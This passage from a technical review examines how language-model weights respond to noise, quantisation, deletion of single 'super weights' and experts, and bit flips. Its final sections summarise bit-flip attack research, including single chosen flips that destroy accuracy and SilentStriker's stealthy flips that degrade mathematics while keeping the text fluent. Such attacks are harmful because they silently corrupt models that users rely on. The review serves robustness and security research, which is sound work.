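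Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer, an effect they call progressive sensitivity. Perplexity after the noise first fell with longer training, because the models were improving, then rose once the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement. With more noise, perplexity began to rise after less training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

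They also proved that this happens in a two-layer linear network of the kind Braun and colleagues studied. It learns the components of its target one at a time, strongest first. Learning a component of strength s lowers the loss by s². It also enlarges the weights, which amplify the noise, so the expected damage from noise grows by about 2dγ²s, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the noise scale. The loss under noise therefore changes by

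s(2dγ² − s),

which is positive once s is below 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a component of strength 2 lowers the noisy loss by 3. Learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06, even though the loss without noise still falls by 0.04. The last and weakest things the network learns cost more in fragility than they add in accuracy.

The two groups' noise experiments differ in several ways.

| | Chen and colleagues | Springer and colleagues |
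|---|---|---|
| Model size | 127 million weights | 15 to 90 million weights |
| Training tokens per weight | up to about 160 | about 130 to 4,300 for the 30-million-weight model |
| Noise | same scale for every weight | scaled to the spread of the starting weights |
| Models compared | one run at different points | a separate full run for each length |
| Result | basin widens | same noise does more harm |

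Both groups kept the noise fixed as training went on, so its scaling probably doesn't explain the opposite trends. The amount of training is a more likely reason, because Chen's run ends about where the range for Springer's 30-million-weight model begins. Tolerance may grow early in training and shrink later, although neither group followed a single model through both phases.

Chen's main results use pass/fail scores, which can stay flat while perplexity rises. Chen's finding that larger models have wider basins is also compatible with Springer's results, because it compares model sizes, not training lengths. Springer and colleagues found no harm from longer training in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the 1-billion-weight model, so the larger model may not have trained long enough for harm to appear.

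Springer's results do conflict with Chen's suggestion that extra training protects a model from later damage. Springer's evidence is stronger, at least for small models, because it covers much longer training and includes fine-tuning. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), several of whom belong to Springer's group, found the same trend in models with 60 million weights in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. With the standard optimiser, models trained on more tokens, up to 192 billion, lost more of their original ability when fine-tuned on code.

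Longer training may not be the direct cause, though. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to the falling learning rate in pretraining, which lets sharpness rise. Watts and colleagues' experiments support this. Models trained with a higher peak learning rate, or a shorter decline at the end, forgot less for the same amount of new learning, even when they started with a slightly worse loss. Training with SAM, which seeks flat regions, reduced the rise in the original loss after fine-tuning on code from 0.5 to 0.1.

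### Noise that improves a model

Random noise can also make a model better at a particular task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 chat models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and added noise of scale 0.005 to each copy. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

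If noise only changed a few borderline answers at random, about half the copies would match or beat the original, so 64% is less remarkable than it sounds. But larger models also had more copies that beat the original by a clear margin, such as five percentage points, which random changes to a few answers would rarely produce.

Chen's Qwen2.5-7B lost about half its programming score at this noise scale. The two results are compatible because a copy tends to gain on some tasks and lose on others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that the rankings agreed less as models grew. Some copies were unusually good at mathematics and poor at chemistry. All the copies of a model had moved almost exactly the same distance, so the distance did not indicate which tasks had improved.

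Gan and Isola conclude that a dense "thicket" of specialists surrounds a large model's weights. They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. They trained it on many kinds of curve, then added noise to copies of its weights. The copies continued a straight line in many different ways, some better than the original's. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so it had nothing to gain from noise. Adding noise to an untrained network produced nothing useful.

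The effect is also the basis of a training method that makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, tests each on 200 examples of a task, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new question by vote. With the same amount of training compute, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods. However, part of the gain is superficial. For a 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points came from putting correct answers in the required format, and 12.3 from solving problems the original model had got wrong.

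Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains but disputed the explanation. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct solved 66.6% of Countdown puzzles unmodified and 90.8% with noise added to all its weights, followed by selection and voting. Adding noise to a single layer gave much of the same improvement, and adding it to one component of the first layer gave at least 85% of the improvement.

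They then left the weights alone and gave each copy a random bonus or penalty for every token in the vocabulary, keeping these values the same at every position and for every question. With the same number of copies and voters, this raised the model's score on a set of competition maths problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, while noise in all the weights raised it to 74.7%. When Dufour and colleagues allowed both methods 5,000 copies, the results showed no statistically significant difference on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method was better on three of the other six.

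Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of answers, the selection of good copies and the vote. For a strong model, voting over ordinary random samples from the original was often enough, and scored 77.7% on the same mathematics problems. Weaker models also needed the selection step, because most of their samples were wrong. Averaging the weights of the selected copies gave a model little better than the original on Countdown and slightly worse at mathematics, as one would expect if the copies' noise mostly cancels out.

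Dufour and colleagues' reply explains why the voting method works better than it explains why so many single copies improve. They show that small noise in the weights mainly shifts the scores of the output tokens almost linearly. This linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the top token at a noise scale of 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola had counted improved copies at 0.005. The reply's language experiments also stop at 7 billion weights, while the highest shares of improved copies came from a model with 32 billion. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may exist around a model's weights, and argue only that the gains don't require it.

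Gröger, Wen and Brbić offer a further account in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026). They trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's internal activations, using the same vectors for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unadapted models. They conclude that the models already had the abilities and needed only a constant shift in their activations to use them. On this view, random noise improves a model when it happens to produce a suitable shift, which is more likely if many different shifts work.

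To test this, they trained such a push for each of nine behaviours, like answering in a particular language, then rescaled and rotated it to see how much change it tolerated. Typically, at least half the benefit remained when they scaled the push to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its original strength, or rotated it by up to 50 degrees. They also made 300 noisy copies of each model, kept the 20 best for each behaviour and retested them on new examples. In the eight models where this search found any improvement that held up on the new examples, behaviours that tolerated more change in the push also had more successful copies (rank correlation 0.43). Across all the models, the search succeeded in none of the quarter of cases with the least tolerance and in 17% of the quarter with the most.

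That moderately supports the account but doesn't fully explain how random noise succeeds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random push is almost always close to 90 degrees from any particular trained one, well beyond the 50-degree tolerance measured for a trained push. Random noise must therefore usually succeed through some other push. The measured tolerance may also partly reflect how readily a model shows the behaviour at all.

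### Rounding every weight

The most common reason to disturb all of a model's weights is to save memory. Quantising the weights to 4 bits shrinks a model to about a quarter of its usual size.

The size of the rounding errors depends on the number of bits. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.04 and 0.04.

| Bits per weight | Values available | Gap between values | Typical rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
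| 8 | 256 | 0.0003 | 0.00009 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0053 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.027 | 0.0077 |

In Chen's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B kept its mathematics score under noise of scale 0.0015 but could no longer program at 0.006. If rounding errors acted like random noise, a model with weights in this range would work almost as well when stored at 4 bits and fail at 2 bits. Under the quadratic formula, 2-bit errors would do about 25 times as much damage as 4-bit errors, and the formula underestimates the damage from large disturbances.

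Published results follow roughly this pattern. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports that the best methods can round weights to 4 bits with almost no loss in performance, but that performance falls steeply below that. Its 2-bit model kept 90% of the original's average accuracy at answering questions, with careful choices of number format, of the sample text used to set the rounding, and of further training to repair the damage. That training moves the weights again, so the result does not show that a model can tolerate 2-bit rounding without it.

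*Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) is less positive about 4-bit weights, which it calls a significant challenge. On a 7-billion-weight model, two advanced methods kept 95.1% and 96.9% of the original's accuracy on reasoning tasks. The two papers may describe a similar loss differently, since a few percent matters more to some users than to others. Rounding each weight to the nearest available value did about as well as the advanced methods. When the model's internal activity was also stored in 8 bits, rounding kept 95.4% of the accuracy, compared with 94.5% and 97.1% for the advanced methods.

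The original weights and the grid determine the rounding errors, so the errors are not really random. Many methods exploit this by running the model on a small sample of text and choosing roundings that keep each layer's output close to the original, which steers the displacement towards flatter directions. Errors can also matter far more in some weights than in others, most of all in the super weights described in the next section. Two quantised models with equally long displacements can therefore differ greatly in quality. The share of accuracy a model keeps also understates how much its behaviour has changed, since Singh found compressed models that matched their originals' scores while getting different questions right.

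How a model is trained affects how well it tolerates rounding of its weights, much as it affects tolerance of noise. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained it on 50 billion more, once with the standard method and once with SAM. After 4-bit rounding, the SAM version lost 40% less benchmark performance than the standard version.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that the peak learning rate and the shape of its decline affected the damage from rounding more than the length of training did. The paper also tested OLMo-2 models with 7 billion weights, pretrained at four learning rates. Higher rates led to less damage, even between models with the same loss before rounding.

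## Experiments that delete a single weight

Random noise changes every weight slightly, while deleting a weight sets it to zero and leaves the billions of others unchanged. Most weights in a language model can be deleted this way without any visible effect, but many models have a few whose deletion reduces their output to gibberish.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such a weight in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, and called it a super weight. They tested the model with and without this weight on seven sets of questions and two collections of text, WikiText-2 from Wikipedia and C4 from the web.

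| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 | 7.57 |

On WikiText-2, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 18% to less than 0.1%. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Some multiple-choice scores stayed above chance, although Yu and colleagues describe the overall result as guessing. The damaged model scored 39.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%.

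Deleting the 7,000 other weights moved the model farther than deleting the super weight, because some of them were larger than it. If all these weights were about the same size, the displacement would be about 84 times as long. Yet deleting the 7,000 weights lowered accuracy by one point, compared with 35 points for the super weight.

Deleting a weight displaces the model by the size of that weight. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, put the largest weights in OLMo-1B at about 0.83. Adding noise of scale 0.001 to all 1.28 billion weights would move the model by about 36, over 40 times as far as deleting one of those largest weights. But the noise would change a weight of 0.83 by only about 0.1%, while deletion removes it entirely, so a model that still works after the noise may fail after the deletion.

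### Why a larger weight can matter less

Most of the super weights that Yu and colleagues found are in the down projections of early layers. Most of the models they examined had three or fewer, and none had more than six. Instruction-tuned versions of a model had them in the same places as the original.

Each output of a down projection is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose one of the 11,008 inputs is 500 and its weight is 1, while the other inputs are around 0.5 and their weights around 0.02. The large input contributes 500 to the output, and the others contribute about 0.01 each, some positive and some negative, which typically add up to about 1. Deleting the large input's weight therefore cuts the output from about 500 to about 1. Deleting a weight of 2 on an input of 0.5 would change the output by only 1, even though that weight is twice as large.

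Yu and colleagues call the huge output a super activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, had already described such values, some of them 100,000 times larger than other activations in the same model. In LLaMA-2-7B they appear in two fixed dimensions of the residual stream, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their size hardly depends on the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that they exceeded 65,536 in Gemma-3, roughly the largest number that a common 16-bit format can store.

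The large input arises because a feed-forward block multiplies two signals together. If one number x dominates what enters the block, both signals can grow in proportion to x, and their product can grow as x². Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that in each of six models, one such number controls the massive activations. In Llama-3.2-1B, where massive activations reach about 400, this number averages 8.8 for the first token. In the paper's example, every other number entering the block for that token was below 2 in size.

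The residual stream then carries the value through the network, because each layer only adds to what is already there. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced this in Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). One or two early blocks create the massive activations, and the middle blocks add hundreds of times less to the same positions. A few blocks near the end cancel the activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The network therefore carries a large constant through most of its depth, and deleting the super weight changes that constant for every text.

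### What the super activation explains

In Llama-7B, deleting the super weight shrank the super activation by 75%. To see whether this shrinkage caused the damage, Yu and colleagues left the weight at zero but restored the activation in the layer where it first appears. Mean accuracy rose from 35% to about 50%, which they count as recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy.

That figure may be too high. On two of the seven tests, the partly repaired model's score equals the original's to the second decimal place, which looks more like a copying error than a full recovery. Recovery on the other five averages about 31%. Perplexity on WikiText-2 improved only from 1,211 to 721, which reversed about 10% of the rise in loss. Most of the damage must therefore have some other cause. One candidate is the super weight's effect on other tokens, since it feeds the same position of the residual stream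 for every token.

Deleting the super weight also makes the model more likely to predict filler words. In Llama-7B, the average probability of "the" roughly doubled, while the probability of a full stop rose about fivefold and of a comma about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress filler words. But a model that could no longer use the context would also predict the most common words, so the shift could be a side effect of the damage.

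Researchers disagree about whether the collapse involves attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention from all later tokens regardless of its meaning. Many researchers attribute sinks to massive activations. Mao and colleagues weakened the sink in Llama-3.2-1B by changing the one number that controls the model's massive activations, which cut the first token's share of attention in the next layer from 89% to about 46%. But Yu and colleagues found that deleting super weights ruined their models' quality even though the sinks remained, so the loss of sinks can't explain the collapse in those models.

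*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that changes to a language model's design can suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. Particular networks therefore acquire their dependence on a super weight during training. How this happens is still an open question, according to Apple, where Yu and colleagues did much of their work.

### Near the trained value

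Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3. All four models they list improved at some factor above 1. At the best factor, mean accuracy rose from 70.1% to 70.5% in Llama-7B and by 0.1 points or less in the other three. They chose each factor by its score on the same tests, so these gains may be due to chance.

Accuracy therefore changed by less than half a point between the trained value and the best factor, but by 35 points between the trained value and zero. This resembles the earlier example, in which deleting a weight did great harm even though the loss had almost no curvature at the weight's trained value. The comparison is loose, because accuracy can stay level while the loss rises. A flipped bit can also multiply a weight by far more than 3.

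One likely reason that increasing the weight has little effect is that each block first rescales its input to a fixed length. Suppose a token's residual stream contains one value of 1,000 and the rest has a total length of 50. After rescaling, the large value is 99.9% of the vector's total length. Doubling it raises this to 99.97%, which would hardly affect later blocks. Cutting it by 75%, as deleting the weight did in Llama-7B, only lowers its share to 98%, but raises the rest of the vector from 5% of the total length to 20%. That fourfold increase might affect later blocks.

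Subramanian and colleagues expect the loss to curve very sharply along super weights, because these weights multiply large inputs, which magnify the effect of any change in the weight. They acknowledge that they have not verified this. The rescaling test does not settle the question either, because it measured accuracy and changed the weights by large factors.

Super activations also make models harder to store in fewer bits. If a group of values lies between −1 and 1, the numbers that 8 bits can represent are about 0.008 apart. A single value of 500 in the group widens the gaps to about 2, so most of the other values round to the same number. Storing both the weights and the activations of Llama-7B in 8 bits raised its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.68 to 5.83. Keeping only the super activation exact lowered it to 5.74, three quarters of the improvement from SmoothQuant, a method that rescales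 every channel.

### Which models collapse

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on ten models. In five of them, they deleted the super weights that Yu and colleagues had identified from spikes in the models' activity, and all five models collapsed.

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
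| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → too large to compute | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → too large to compute | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. The test only requires the model to rank a few given answers, and a model that can no longer write a sentence may still rank them correctly.

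The researchers deleted the two largest down-projection weights in each of the other five models: Gemma-2-9B-it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and three Llama models (3.2-1B, 3.2-3B and 3.1-8B-Instruct). Perplexity and accuracy hardly changed in any of them. This experiment can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the phenomenon doesn't apply to all language models. Yu and colleagues had already found that most large weights can be deleted without harm, because a weight's effect also depends on its input.

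At least one of the five models has weights of this kind. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) used activation spikes to pick four weights in Llama-3.2-1B. When those four were set to zero, the model answered a simple equation by repeating the same word fragments. All four weights multiply the same input. Mao and colleagues independently found that this input almost entirely determines the model's massive activations. They also found the mechanism in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but did not delete single weights from it.

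Deleting very few weights can also damage larger models. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, deleted the weights that produce the five largest inputs to the down projection in one early layer. In Llama-3.1-405B, these weights make up about 0.00004% of the model. Deleting them raised its average perplexity on three text datasets from 3.6 to 1,135 and cut its mean accuracy from 81.3% to 38.1%.

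Oh and colleagues then kept those weights and deleted everything else in the same two weight matrices. This removed thousands of times as many weights, but the model's accuracy fell only to 76.4%. Llama-3-8B also did worse after the small deletion (39.4% accuracy) than after the large one (71.0%). Other designs withstood deletion better. Mixtral got considerably worse but did not break down completely, even when the researchers deleted the weights behind 50 of the largest inputs.

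### Training only the largest weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether these few important weights are a good place to fine-tune a model, using OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and ARC-Easy questions. They trained between 100 and 8,192 selected weights and froze the rest. In other runs, they also trained the weights next to the selected ones in the weight matrix.

| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Weights trained | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
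|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% |
| Selected weights | 100 | 25.3% |
| Selected weights | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Selected weights and their neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random weights in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA on attention | 2.1 million | 66.9% |
| LoRA on the down projections | 1.3 million | 68.8% |

Training the selected weights reduced accuracy to chance, and the same happened in OLMo-7B. The loss on the training questions fell while perplexity on other text rose sharply. Training the same number of random weights slightly improved the model, though in a single run, so the drop in accuracy was not caused by training so few weights. Ten repeated LoRA runs averaged only 62.9%, so the gaps between the successful methods are little evidence that one is better than another.

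Few of the weights that the paper calls super weights can be super weights in Yu's sense, since Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B. The paper also describes its selection inconsistently, as a ranking by size in the methods section and as based on activation spikes in the limitations section. The experiment is better evidence about training only a model's largest weights than about super weights. All the runs used the same learning rate, and a lower one might have avoided the collapse.

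Training changed the selected weights by 8.2% on average and by 31% at most. The paper contrasts this with an average of 0.15% under LoRA, but it measured that figure at the same row and column positions in the attention matrices, because this version of LoRA does not change the down projections. The 4,096 random weights are a fairer comparison. They probably moved about as far as the 4,096 selected ones, because the optimiser, a version of Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. If so, two displacements of similar length in the same layers had opposite effects on the model.

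### Models with many experts

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. One might expect any one weight to matter less in these models, because most tokens never pass through it.

Su and colleagues nevertheless found a few "super experts" on which these models depend heavily. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among its 6,144 experts. Removing them raised its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 8.7 to 59.9 and cut its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 88.0% to 1.4%. Removing three random experts left perplexity at 8.7 and the maths score at 89.0%. Super experts create the model's massive activations, and the router sends the first token to them almost every time. Removing them also destroyed the attention sinks. Yu and colleagues had not seen this effect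 when they deleted super weights from ordinary models.

DeepSeek-R1 lost its reasoning ability with a much smaller rise in loss. Removing ten of its 15,677 experts raised perplexity from 3.33 to 5.18, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell from 30% to 19%. But its score on MATH-500 dropped from 97.6% to 4.0%, and it solved no problems from two recent rounds of AIME, a harder competition. It typically repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Perplexity measures each prediction on text the model didn't write, but in a long solution the model builds on its own output, so errors can accumulate.

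Single weights can be just as important in some of these models. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a test by the company Ceramic AI, Wesel (2025) looked for super weights in several mixture-of-experts models. All the models had activation spikes that pointed to candidate weights, but only Qwen3 stopped writing coherently when Wesel deleted the candidates. Its three critical weights were in its three super experts. Su and colleagues also broke Qwen3 by deleting one weight in each of these experts.

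Wesel suggests that Qwen3 is fragile because of how its training spreads work among the experts. Training for most of the other models balances the load within each small batch of text, while Qwen3's balances it over a much larger batch, which lets experts specialise more. Wesel did not test this explanation, which would require expensive training runs. The paper's title makes a claim about language models in general, but Wesel tested only a handful. In the models that kept working after the deletions, some activation spikes remained, so the spikes may come from weights the search did not cover. Su and colleagues also found super experts in DeepSeek and Mixtral models, where removing them did serious damage.

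The two studies of Qwen3 describe the damage differently. Su and colleagues found that the model kept generating text until it reached the length limit, and suggest that super experts help it recognise where a text should end. Wesel found that at ordinary settings the damaged model often ended its reply immediately. To get longer replies, Wesel made the model choose words much more randomly than usual. This may have made the gibberish look worse, although the intact model stayed coherent at the same setting. Neither account of what these weights do seems secure.

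### Repairing the damage with different weights

One researcher tried to repair OLMo-1B after deleting a single super weight. The deletion had raised the model's perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884. The damaged model completed a sentence about Tokyo's location by placing the city in the ocean, then began repeating itself.

To repair the model, the researcher froze every weight except the row of the down projection that had contained the super weight. The researcher then trained a patch, a list of numbers to add to that row, so that the damaged model's predictions would match the original's. After 400 short training steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, reversing about 93% of the rise in loss, and the model again correctly placed Tokyo in Japan.

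| OLMo-1B | Perplexity | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 | 0 |
| One weight deleted | 2,884 | 5.03 |
| Deleted, then patched | 25.2 | 0.37 |

The patch had a length of 3.0, compared with 1.1 for the whole original row, and its cosine similarity with that row was only 0.13, so it did not simply put the missing weight back. Keeping only the patch's 16 largest entries made the model much worse, so it also depended on many small changes.

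The deleted weight's magnitude cannot have been larger than the length of its row, so the damaged model was at most 1.1 away from the original. The patch was 3.0 long, so the repaired model was at least 1.9 away. The repaired model was therefore farther from the original in weight space than the damaged model but much closer in behaviour, so ranking the two by distance would put them in the wrong order. The experiment covers only one model and one small sample of text, and the repaired model is still clearly worse than the original.

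## Bit flips in stored weights

A bit flip can displace a model much less than deleting the same weight would, or many orders of magnitude more, depending on which bit flips and the weight's number format.

### How a computer stores a weight

Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that works like scientific notation with powers of 2. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and seven hold the fraction. The number 0.5 is stored as 1 × 2⁻¹. Flipping its lowest fraction bit changes it to about 0.504. Flipping its highest exponent bit instead changes the exponent from −1 to 127, which gives 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

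Integer formats cannot produce such values. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, describe a common 8-bit version. The software divides the largest weight in a matrix, ignoring its sign, by 127 to get a step size, and stores every weight as a whole number of steps. Seven of the bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 steps, and the sign bit is worth −128. Flipping the sign bit therefore shifts a weight more than any other single flip does, by 128 steps, or about the size of the largest weight in the matrix.

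The table shows what one flip does to a weight of 0.5. The integer entries are for a matrix whose largest weight is 1, so the nearest available value to 0.5 is 64 steps, or 0.504.

| Format | Bit flipped | New value | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | lowest fraction bit | 0.504 | 0.004 |
| bfloat16 | sign | −0.5 | 1 |
| bfloat16 | highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 (5 exponent bits) | highest exponent bit | 32,768 | about 32,768 |
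| 8-bit integer | lowest bit | 0.512 | 0.008 |
| 8-bit integer | sign | −0.504 | 1.008 |

Each of the six changes flips one bit, however far it moves the weight. Conversely, a small change to a weight can flip many bits. In the integer format, 0 is 00000000 and −1 is 11111111, so lowering a weight by one step, from 0 to −1, flips all eight bits. Similarly, the short displacement in *Altair-Nidhogg* changed the stored values of most weights in three layers.

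Flipping one stored bit can also change many weights, because compressed formats often store numbers that a group of weights shares. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) compares formats on one matrix of Llama-3-8B. A selected flip changed one weight in bfloat16 and 70 in AWQ, a popular compressed format. In simulations of two more elaborate formats, it changed 7.3 million weights in one and 16.8 million, practically the whole matrix, in the other.

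### Image classifiers in 2019

Researchers measured the damage from single bit flips in image classifiers before they turned to language models. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied 19 classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. They flipped each bit individually in the eight smallest networks and a selection of bits in the others. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could make the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In 18 of the networks, 40% to 51% of the weights were vulnerable, and most networks had at least one weight where a single flip removed over 90% of the accuracy.

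The damage came from weights that became enormous. Hong and colleagues tested flips in both directions in five networks, and all of the roughly 1.56 million damaging flips went from 0 to 1. An exponent flip from 1 to 0 only shrinks a weight, so it displaces the network no farther than setting that weight to zero would. Sign flips moved a typical weight by at most 2 and did no severe damage either.

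About half the weights were not vulnerable because the ReLU function in these networks zeroes negative signals, so an enormous negative weight often had no effect on the output. The nineteenth network used a variant of ReLU that lets negative signals through, and 99% of its weights were vulnerable.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) showed in *Bit-Flip Attack* that a network's accuracy can also collapse without any enormous weights. They stored the weights of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, as 8-bit integers. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million cut its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing randomly among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

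Those two changes probably moved the network a similar distance. A random flip in an 8-bit integer moves the weight by about 52 steps (the root mean square over the eight bits), so 100 of them move the network by about 520 steps. Thirteen flips of 128 steps each, in different weights, would move it by about 460. The comparison is rough because step sizes differ between layers, but it suggests that the choice of bits mattered much more than the distance.

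### One chosen bit in a language model

A single bit flip can make a language model fail. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. With weights stored in bfloat16, one chosen flip reduced every model's accuracy to zero both on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on a test of whether a film review is positive. They only considered flips that kept the changed weight between the smallest and largest weights in its layer, so the failures did not come from values like 10³⁸. A weight of ordinary size can still do this much harm if it multiplies a very large activation, as super weights do.

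A score of zero on MMLU is worse than guessing, which would score 25%. Guo and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. Each accuracy figure is based on only 100 questions. A flip chosen with MMLU questions also lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on other tests, from 62% to zero on GSM8K and from 83% to 41% on ARC-Easy.

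Bits like these are rare. Guo and colleagues found 40 bits in Qwen3-14B, out of about 237 billion, that could each push its MMLU accuracy below chance if flipped. The true number may be higher, because they tested only 100 candidates at a time.

Failing to find such a bit is weak evidence that a model has none. Other researchers flipped 500 sign bits in an older Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights, and its accuracy on film reviews was still 94%. Guo and colleagues later reduced that accuracy to zero by flipping one bit. Researchers also have to search for worst directions, so the same caution applies to them.

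Wang and colleagues compared five published methods for choosing which bits to flip. Each method picked 64 candidate bits in each of three language models. They stored the affected matrix as 8-bit integers, flipped one candidate, tested the model and restored it. The table adds up the results of all five methods.

| Model | Original perplexity | Flips tested | Perplexity stayed below 100 | Perplexity reached 1,000 | Lost under a tenth of MMLU accuracy | Lost at least half |
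|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8.4 | 320 | 244 | 69 | 235 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.6 | 320 | 316 | 3 | 315 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0 | 320 | 212 | 58 | 197 | 120 |

Most candidate bit flips had little effect, even though every method was designed to find damaging bits. The effect also varied widely between methods. On Llama-2-7B, 61 of the 64 flips from one method raised perplexity to at least 1,000, while none of the 64 from another raised it as high as 100.

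Gemma-2-2B withstood bit flips much better than the other two models. Wang and colleagues suggest that its activations may have less extreme outliers, but they did not test this. Guo and colleagues had a similar result with the newer Gemma3-12B. It was the only one of their seven models that no single integer flip pushed below chance on either test. In bfloat16, however, a single flip could break it, so a model that withstands flips in one format may not withstand them in another.

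### Perplexity and accuracy disagree about the damage

For Llama-2-7B, 69 flips raised perplexity to 1,000 or more, but only two cut the model's accuracy by half. This is partly because accuracy was measured on multiple-choice questions with four options, where random guessing would score 25%, slightly more than half of the undamaged model's 47.1%. Wang and colleagues also tried the same flips in three image-reading models built from Llama-2-7B, using open-ended questions that are hard to guess. All 64 flips from the most damaging method reduced these models' accuracy by at least half.

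Mistral-7B started at 64.1%, so its accuracy had more room to fall. Of the 64 flips from one method, 44 reduced its accuracy by at least half, but only 37 raised its perplexity to 100 or more. At least seven flips therefore reduced accuracy by half or more while perplexity stayed below 100. A perplexity below 100 can still be a large increase from the original 9.0, but a cut-off of 100 would have missed these failures.

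Some flips changed the model's answers but barely changed its score. With one method, 18 flips each made Llama-2-7B give the same answer to more than half the questions, and for 16 of them that answer was "A". With at least 14 of the 18, the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy.

Several flips together can also damage one ability and leave another almost intact. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) flipped 50 bits in an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chosen to spoil the model's answers while keeping its text natural. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 65.7% to 7.6%. Another language model's rating of how natural its replies sounded fell only from 66.0 to 61.1 out of 100. Someone who read a few replies for fluency would probably not notice the damage to its mathematics.

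### Random flips

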